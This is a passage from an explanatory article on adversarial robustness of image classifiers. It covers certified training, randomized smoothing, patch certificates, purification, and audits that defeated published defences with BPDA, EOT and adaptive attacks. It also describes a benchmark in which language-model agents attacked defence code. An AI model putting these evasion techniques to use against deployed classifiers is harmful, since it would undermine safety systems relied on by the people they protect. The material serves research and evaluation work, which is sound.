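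Two methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that is more accurate but hard to verify. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026), trains the new network to produce values close to the teacher's just before the last layer. AD-CERT, from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), trains the new network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that the teacher gives the clean one, and uses a separate interval term to tighten the bounds.

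### What certified networks achieve

Mao and colleagues retrained the main methods with the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, corrected errors in earlier code and tuned each method's settings. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) then tuned the settings again in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*. Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. The first four rows come from Mao and colleagues' benchmark, and the "retuned" rows come from the later study. The developers of CC-Dist and AD-CERT reported the remaining results, except those for SortNet, which they quoted.

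| Training method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with PGD | 88.67% / about 0% | 78.71% / about 0% | 46.78% / about 0% |
| Interval bounds only | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15% / 64.44% | 56.06% / 34.26% | 42.10% / 27.42% |
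| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
| CC-Dist | 81.59% / 64.43% | 55.18% / 35.05% | 43.86% / 27.61% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

Ordinary training of the same seven-layer network gives 91.27% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 47.96% on TinyImageNet. At 2/255, certified training with the better methods therefore lowers clean accuracy by roughly 10 to 12 points. At 8/255, the drop is more than 35 points.

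The zeros for adversarial training are rough estimates because each test used only ten images, and the verifier could not prove robustness for any of them within 1,000 seconds. Larger tests also show that adversarially trained networks are hard to verify, though less so on TinyImageNet. De Palma tried 500 images with similar networks and proved robustness for 1.2% of them on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and 17.4% on TinyImageNet.

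At 8/255, progress has almost stopped for ReLU networks. Pure interval training reaches 35.28% certified accuracy, and the best newer method is about half a point higher. The AD-CERT network withstands AutoAttack on only 36.69% of the test images, so a better verifier could raise its certified accuracy by less than one percentage point. Its adversarially trained teacher has 73.55% clean accuracy and withstands AutoAttack on 41.99% of the images. On this test, making the network provable lowered clean accuracy by almost 20 points and accuracy under attack by about 5 points.

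SortNet, which doesn't use ReLUs, does better at 8/255 because its architecture ensures that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value. A margin can then shrink by at most 2ε, so any image whose margin exceeds 2ε is provably robust, and no search is needed. At the smaller budgets, SortNet is well behind the best ReLU networks.

The choice of settings matters about as much as the choice of method. A weight such as τ trades clean accuracy for certified accuracy, so results from a single setting can make a method look better or worse than it is. Kaulen and colleagues tried 300 settings for each method and test, and looked for those that no other setting beat on both measures. With the settings they found, CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that adds linear relaxation to the interval bounds, improved on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 from 67.60% to 76.33% clean accuracy and from 57.11%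 to 60.94% certified accuracy.

Most of these figures are probably too high, however, because researchers in this field commonly choose their settings using the test images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they instead chose the settings using a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, the results at 2/255 were always worse. Setting those images aside may have left less data for training, which could explain part of the drop.

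On MNIST at ε = 0.3, six certified networks all lacked a proof of robustness for the same 452 test images. If their failures had been independent, almost no images would have lacked a proof from all six. An engineer therefore can't get a proof for every image by training several certified networks and using whichever one has a proof.

Verification time restricts the size of these experiments. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,585 hours to verify their best SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 227 hours and did not change the ranking of the settings. The largest data set in these studies is ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, on which CC-Dist reached 28.62% clean and 14.12% certified accuracy at 1/255.

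### Randomized smoothing

Proving robustness on full-size ImageNet images requires a different method. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, run the network on each copy, and return the most common label. They don't analyse the network's weights. The network together with this vote is called the smoothed classifier.

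Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then gives the same label to every image within ℓ2 distance

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹ again counts standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The proof asks how much damage a change δ could do. Adding δ to the image shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. All that the tester knows about the network is that it gives label A to a share p_A of the original cloud. The least favourable network with that property has a flat decision boundary at right angles to δ. After the shift, it still gives label A with probability

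Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, a shift of 0.3 lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.75, and label A keeps its majority until the shift reaches 0.64, where the probability falls to 0.5. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no larger radius follows from p_A and p_B alone. Earlier proofs by Lecuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues gave smaller radii for the same vote.

The argument requires no assumptions about the network, so it applies to any architecture of any size. Each row of the ImageNet results below uses the noise level that worked best for that radius.

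| ℓ2 radius | Clean accuracy of the smoothed classifier | Certified accuracy | Noise, σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

More noise allows larger certified radii but hides more of the picture. Even at σ = 0.25, the noise moves an ImageNet picture of 150,528 values by about 97 in ℓ2 distance, nearly 200 times the certified radius of 0.5.

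These radii are small by the standards of the ℓ∞ attacks discussed earlier. Changing every value in such an image by 4/255 gives an ℓ2 distance of 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table. If an attacker spreads a distance of 0.64 evenly over the image, each value changes by less than half a brightness level. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has far fewer values, the same distance allows every value to change by 2.9 levels. Smoothing therefore suits ℓ2 budgets much better than ℓ∞ budgets on large images.

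### How many noisy copies does a guarantee need?

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the tester must estimate it by sampling. Suppose 900 of 1,000 noisy copies get the label "cat". The true probability might be lower than 0.9, but with 99.9% confidence it is at least about 0.87. The other labels then have a combined probability of at most 0.13, and the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is 0.56 instead of 0.64. If 90,000 of 100,000 copies get the label "cat", the lower limit is about 0.897 and the radius is 0.63.

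The number of copies also limits the radius a tester can certify. If all n copies get the same label, p_A is at least 0.001^(1/n) with 99.9% confidence. At σ = 0.5, this gives a radius of 1.23 for 1,000 copies and 1.91 for 100,000, so doubling the radius by sampling alone quickly becomes impractical.

If the vote is close, the smoothed classifier abstains. With 530 votes out of 1,000, the lower limit is 0.48, so the tester can't be confident that the leading label has a majority.

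A certificate of this kind can be false, unlike a correct proof from a verifier. At 99.9% confidence per image, a tester who certifies 10,000 images should expect up to ten false certificates. Taking more copies can increase the radius at the same confidence, or the confidence at the same radius.

Every copy needs its own run of the network. On hardware that classifies 1,000 images per second, 100,000 copies of one image take 100 seconds, and a test set of 10,000 images takes almost 12 days. Finding the most common label without calculating a radius takes fewer copies, perhaps 100 if the vote is clear, but this still multiplies the computation for each prediction by 100, which is a serious obstacle for a camera that has to react at once.

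### Putting a denoiser in front of an existing classifier

An ordinary classifier usually does badly on noisy pictures, so smoothing it directly gives small radii or none. The classifier is usually trained on noisy images to fix this, which again means new weights. Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second network, trained to remove noise, in front of it. For each copy, the system adds noise, runs the denoiser and then runs the classifier, and it takes the vote as before. The formula for R still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together can be treated as one network.

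Suppose that an existing classifier labels only 40% of the noisy copies of a cat correctly at σ = 0.25. The correct label has no majority, so it cannot be certified. If denoising the copies first raises this share to 90%, the certified radius is 0.32, before allowing for sampling error. The guarantee comes from the vote over noisy copies, so cleaning the picture once with the same denoiser would not provide it.

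Of all the approaches to provable robustness, this comes closest to a repair. It needs no access to the classifier's weights, so even a customer of an online service could use it, though only by paying for hundreds or thousands of queries per image. The system can also compute a radius for any new image, not just for known adversarial examples. However, a better denoiser makes the system slower, because the denoiser has to clean every copy.

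Methods that use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise, achieve the strongest ImageNet results in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026). The paper's own method, GenEllips, derives its certificates from the features of a pretrained network. It outperformed every method that doesn't use diffusion models and ran 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion-based ones. The competing figures come from a benchmark that Li and colleagues published in 2023, so the comparison may leave out newer methods. Mao and colleagues already considered that benchmark outdated for certified training, where its best result on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 51%.

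### Certificates against adversarial patches

A sticker can change the pixels beneath it completely, so a defence can't assume that each pixel changes only slightly. Most certified defences against adversarial patches rely instead on the patch covering only part of the image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a common type that makes many copies of an image, each showing only one strip of it, and has the classifier vote on each copy. A patch can change only the votes from the strips it touches.

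An image gets a certificate only if the winning label's lead is more than twice the number of strips that a patch can touch. If 14 of 17 strips vote "panda" and three vote "cat", a patch that touches three strips can at worst change the result to 11 against six, so it cannot change the label. With four votes for "panda" and one for "cat", a patch that touches two strips could change the result to two against three, so the image gets no certificate. PatchCleanser instead masks parts of the picture, and certifies an image only if the classifier gives the right label under every mask.

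The guarantees are still modest. PatchGuard, a voting defence, certified 47.6% of the ImageNet pictures that it labelled correctly. Zhou and colleagues developed CostCert for services that show several suggestions, such as a shopping app, so it guarantees only that the right label is among the top k predictions. For patches 96 pixels wide, CostCert certified up to 57.3% of the pictures, while PatchGuard certified none.

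### Changes and images outside the guarantee

Like any claim of robustness, a certificate covers only one kind of change up to a set size. The robustness may carry over to other kinds, such as rotation or fog, but only tests can show whether it does. Mao and colleagues tested certified MNIST networks on 15 kinds of corruption not used in training. The networks were generally more robust than ordinary ones, but they failed when the brightness of the whole image changed.

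Certified accuracy is also an average over test images. At 65%, about a third of the images are either misclassified or have no proof of robustness, and an attacker who can choose the image will choose one of those. The engineer has to decide what the system does when a verifier runs out of time or a smoothed classifier abstains. It could pass the image to a person, but then an attacker could flood the system with images that cause abstentions.

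An image received in use may already have been altered. A certificate still helps, because if the network gives the same label to every image within ε of the received one, it also gives that label to the original, provided the alteration was no larger than ε. But the system doesn't know the correct label, so the certificate establishes only that the label is constant, and that label may be wrong. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the AD-CERT network mislabels 46% of the clean test images. A network that labelled every image "cat" would be certified on every CIFAR-10 image at any ε, with 10% accuracy.

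## Can the network be left as it is and its inputs checked or cleaned?

An engineer can also check or clean images before they reach the classifier, leaving its weights unchanged and avoiding retraining. The same safeguard can protect several classifiers, including one that a company rents and cannot modify. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, say interest in cleaning images is growing because the defence is separate from training.

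Detectors reject suspicious images. Purification tries to remove the perturbation, and rectification tries to recover the right label from an image that a detector has flagged as adversarial.

### Rejecting suspicious images

Roth and colleagues published a typical detector in 2019. They assumed that noise disturbs the scores of an adversarial example more than those of an ordinary image. The detector adds random noise η to many copies of an image x and computes, for each class i other than the predicted class y,

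dᵢ = [z_y(x) − zᵢ(x)] − E[z_y(x + η) − zᵢ(x + η)],

where z stands for the scores and E for the average over the noise. The result dᵢ is the amount by which noise shrinks the predicted class's lead. If any dᵢ exceeds a threshold, the detector rejects the image. The engineer sets the thresholds to keep false alarms at a chosen rate.

Suppose that the right class leads by 6 on a clean picture and by 5.5 after noise is added, so d is 0.5. PGD raises the loss as far as it can, so the wrong class might lead by 20 on its adversarial example and by 8 with noise, and d is 12. An attack that minimizes the change to the picture stops just past the decision boundary, where the wrong class might lead by only 0.1 and trail by 4 with noise, so d is 4.1. A threshold of 2 would flag both adversarial examples and let the clean picture through.

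Neither attack was designed to avoid detection, however. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) designed one that was. They picked an ordinary image from another class and used PGD to give the altered image nearly the same scores, so that its lead looked normal. Roth and colleagues had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Against the new attack, the detector caught 17% of the adversarial examples with one type of noise and 10% with ten types. When the attack also accounted for the noise, the detector caught none but still flagged some clean images.

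Other detectors have fared similarly. Carlini and Wagner evaded ten of them in early work, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts.

### Cleaning images with a diffusion model

A diffusion model normally starts from pure noise, but a purifier starts from the suspicious image x′ and first adds some noise to it:

x_t = √a · x′ + √(1 − a) · η.

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the picture remains. The model then removes the noise step by step, and the classifier labels the result. The denoising is meant to remove the attacker's changes as well.

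Diffusion models usually scale pixel values to lie between −1 and 1, where a budget of 8/255 becomes 0.063. With a = 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times the largest remaining adversarial change. But random changes mostly cancel, so in a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of equal size, the attack would still move the score about ten times as far as the noise typically does. Noise alone is therefore not enough, and the denoiser has to remove the attack. *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the perturbation persists in the noisy image and can pass into the purified one.

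Adding more noise hides more of both the attack and the picture. In CIFAR-10 tests, *DiffAttack* (2023) found that clean accuracy fell as noise increased, while robust accuracy was highest at a moderate noise level. Unlike denoised smoothing, cleaning an image once gives no guarantee of robustness.

### Attacking the image a second time

Rejecting an altered stop sign doesn't tell a car to stop. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, therefore try to recover the original label by attacking the image again:

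1. Take an image that a detector has flagged, together with the label the classifier gives it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, treating this label as the correct one.
3. Move the pixels in the direction that raises the loss until the label changes.
4. Return the new label.

Pushing the input slightly away from its predicted class needs no training and no knowledge of the original image. It assumes that the adversarial example lies just past the boundary between the original class and the predicted one. For example, if an altered image of a cat scores 5.1 for "dog", 5.0 for "cat" and 1 for "truck", a tiny push away from "dog" restores the label "cat". If the scores are 9 for "dog", 6 for "truck" and 5 for "cat", the same push may change the label to "truck".

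Morimoto and colleagues tested the method against seven attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 successful adversarial examples for each combination. When the attacker accepted any wrong label, the method recovered the right one in 91% to 100% of cases. It did worse when the attacker aimed for a label that the classifier had ranked as unlikely. On CIFAR-10, when the target was the label ranked fifth, it recovered 87.7% of the examples made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, which is designed to make small changes, but only 12.2% of those made with the fast gradient sign method.

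The high success rates depend on attacks that stopped early. On CIFAR-10, adversarial examples from an iterative attack much like PGD differed from their originals by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.27. If spread evenly over the image, that distance would change each value by little more than one brightness level, while the usual limit is eight. An attacker who knew about the rectifier could change the image further within that limit, moving it deeper into the wrong class or to a point where a third class is closer than the original. Morimoto and colleagues don't report such an attack.

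The method also assumes that every image it receives is adversarial. If a detector wrongly flags a clean image that the classifier labelled correctly, the second attack replaces the right label with a wrong one. Morimoto and colleagues paired their method with A²D, a detector that flags images whose labels are unusually easy to change. One version of A²D detected 94.0% of the adversarial examples on CIFAR-10, averaged over four attacks. The combined system labelled about 89% of the adversarial examples correctly but mislabelled 13.4% of the clean images. Another version of A²D wrongly flagged only 3.6% of the clean images but missed almost half of the adversarial examples made with the fast gradient sign method.

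### Why hidden gradients look like robustness

PGD fails if a network is robust, but it also fails if the gradient doesn't lead towards the adversarial examples. The second case is called gradient masking. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest of ten levels before classification. A very small change to a pixel usually has no effect after rounding, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move. A larger change can still move the rounded value to another level and fool the network.

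Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed ways around it. For a step g that has no useful gradient but changes the image only slightly, such as rounding or JPEG compression, they run g normally when computing the scores. When computing the gradient, they pretend that g left the image unchanged:

∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at g(x).

They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still makes progress.

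Random noise hides the gradient in another way, by changing it on each run of the network. If the useful part of the gradient at one pixel is 1 and the random part has a standard deviation of 5, a single run gives the correct sign only 58% of the time. Averaging the gradient over 100 runs reduces that standard deviation to 0.5, and the sign is then correct 98% of the time. This averaging is called expectation over transformation (EOT).

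Defences that run a network many times in a row can also make the gradient vanish or explode, as happens in a very deep network. An attacker can often replace the sequence with a simpler approximation when computing the gradient.

Some results suggest masking, and Athalye and colleagues list five of them:

- A single-step attack works better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack works better than a white-box one.
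- Random search finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.
- Some images survive even an unlimited budget.

Passing these checks doesn't prove robustness. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that the list doesn't cover every case. Masking can even arise without rounding or randomness. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) traces a severe case to an ordinary convolutional network placed in front of the classifier.

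### The audits of 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the accepted defences that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and one, Defense-GAN, partially, leaving it with 55% accuracy on MNIST. The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training.

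Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen defences from leading conferences to illustrate different ideas. By then nearly all developers tested their defences with adaptive attacks, but many reused an attack designed for an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues defeated all thirteen using only known techniques. They offered their code or adversarial examples to the developers. One team didn't reply, and all the others acknowledged that the attacks worked.

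The table shows accuracy under attack for the defences that have clear before-and-after figures. The budget is about 8/255, except for image quilting, which uses an ℓ2 budget.

| Defence | Audit | Images | Developers' figure | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (pixel values as strings of ones and zeros) | 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
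| Image quilting and similar transformations | 2018 | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 2018 | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend (purification with a generative model) | 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 0% |
| The same, with adversarial training | 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |

k-Winners-Take-All changes the network itself, but it shows masking at its most extreme. Xiao and colleagues replaced ReLU with a function that keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. They did this deliberately to destroy the gradient, since even a 0.1% change to the input makes the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues averaged gradients at 20,000 random points around the image, which smoothed out the jumps.

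The defence also undid the benefit of adversarial training, because the training attack couldn't reliably find adversarial examples. In the AutoAttack comparison, Xiao's network still had 18.50% robust accuracy, so a standard set of attacks can also make a defence look much more robust than it is.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

A 2024 defence by Fort and Lakshminarayanan seemed more promising. It feeds the network copies of the image at several resolutions, with random noise added to each. A small classifier is attached to each of several layers, and a rule called CrossMax combines their scores. The rule first shifts each layer's scores so that its top class scores zero, then subtracts from each class's scores the highest one across the layers. For each class, it then takes, for example, the third-highest of the resulting scores. This reduces the influence of a single layer that is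 overconfident in the wrong label.

Attacks on this network with no limit on how much they could change the image produced recognisable shapes, such as cat-like features when the target was "cat". Researchers had seen this before in robust networks and took it as a sign that the gradients were useful. The network kept 61.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack without adversarial training.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) replaced CrossMax with a plain average, computed adversarial examples for this easier-to-attack version, and tested them on the original defense. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255 after each addition to the attack.

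| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on the version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over the random noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result from two adaptive attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Audits can be wrong too. The first version of this one had a bug that allowed perturbations up to ten times the budget. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results. They now recommend saving the adversarial images to disk and having a separate program check the budget and the labels.

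### Diffusion purification under stronger attacks

Robustness estimates for diffusion purification have also fallen, partly because early tests only approximated its gradient. To compute the exact gradient, an attacker has to follow it back through dozens of denoising steps, and storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. One approximation, BPDA, works well against blurring and JPEG compression, which barely change a clean image, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that it works poorly against diffusion models, which change even clean images considerably.

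The remedy is gradient checkpointing, which stores only some of the intermediate results and recomputes the others when needed. *ADBM* (2024) combines it with PGD, using many steps and averaging over the noise. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), the original evaluations overestimated the robustness of these purifiers, and two later ones measured it at 46.84% and 45.83% on CIFAR-10. *ADBM* lists the second figure alongside a clean accuracy of 90.49%. These purifiers are about as robust as the adversarially trained network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017, and far less robust than the current leader, which reaches 73.71%.

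Even these figures may be too high. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked a diffusion purifier on 64 correctly classified images. After 100 steps of PGD, the estimated worst-case accuracy was 14.1%, or nine images. Worst-case accuracy is a stricter measure than accuracy averaged over the purifier's random noise, so this result isn't directly comparable with the 46%.

Another attack, DiffBreak, makes smooth, gradual changes that resemble natural variation in a picture, which denoisers have trouble removing. *TARO* (2026) reports that two standard purifiers had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under DiffBreak. The attack doesn't keep to the usual ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget, so this result shows that the protection is limited, not that the earlier estimates were wrong. *TARO* also presents a new purifier that did much better, but so far the evidence comes from its developers.

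Much of the remaining robustness seems to come from randomness. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker the purifier's random choices in advance and concluded that the purifiers mainly evade the attack and can't remove the perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* likewise found that purification usually smooths the perturbation and rarely restores the original image.

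Purifiers are still difficult to evaluate. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) cites limited memory and unstable results caused by the random noise. *NADD* (2026) presents another purifier and averages each gradient over 20 random draws when evaluating it. That may be too few for some purifiers, since the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" kept improving with more draws, up to about 100.

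### Can software do the auditing?

Each audit took experts a lot of work, and Tramèr and colleagues argued that adaptive attacks can't be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could carry out such attacks. AI agents were given the code of a defence and 1,000 images to attack. An agent succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

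The best agent on real research code, which used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, defeated 11 of 51 defences. It got 31 to run in a usable form, obtained gradients for 22, and made a single-step attack work on 13. Most failures therefore came before the attack. No model defeated any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that the old version didn't have.

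The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet successfully attacked 18 of 24 defences that had been rewritten as teaching exercises. Carlini and colleagues caution that a successful attack in this test doesn't prove that the published defence is broken, because they may have used simplified versions or poor settings. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are long out of date, so these results are weak evidence of what current agents can do. The cost was already low, between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

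### Is it enough to raise the attacker's cost?

Defenders can reply that the audits assume too strong an attacker. Few real attackers have the network's weights, and some get only a few tries before someone notices. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) similarly examines whether defences that fail against a white-box attacker could still stop a weaker one.

There is some evidence that a filter can stop less skilled attackers even if an expert could evade it. Tramèr and colleagues observe that even the best transferred attacks typically succeed less than half the time. The successful attack in *Keep It Real* used two A100 processors for two days, or about one and a half processor-hours per image. A different approach, which trained a network to imitate the purifier, took about 2,000 processor-hours. Many attackers would look for an easier target rather than use that much computing time. Some don't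 optimise their images at all, like those who cropped and blurred pictures to get past the phishing detector, and a simple filter might stop them.

The number of attempts an attacker gets can greatly affect how well a randomised defence works. Tramèr and colleagues found that one randomised MNIST classifier mislabelled even unaltered digits 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker who submits the same digit three times has a 14% to 27% chance of at least one error, which rises to 64% to 88% with 20 submissions. Limiting queries would therefore offer real protection here that randomness alone would not.

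Athalye and colleagues argue that computation time is not a measure of robustness, so a network is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one. Developers have also overestimated the computation an attack needs. The researchers who proposed random resizing and padding dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues carried it out with complete success. Attacks tend to need less computation as researchers publish better methods, and an attacker may be able to reuse one successful image many times. The defender has to run the purifier on every image, including ordinary ones.

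The argument that a defence makes attacks take more effort is much stronger for an online service that returns only labels, limits queries and can block accounts than for a classifier inside a car or a phone. An attacker can buy the car or phone and test images in private as often as they like.
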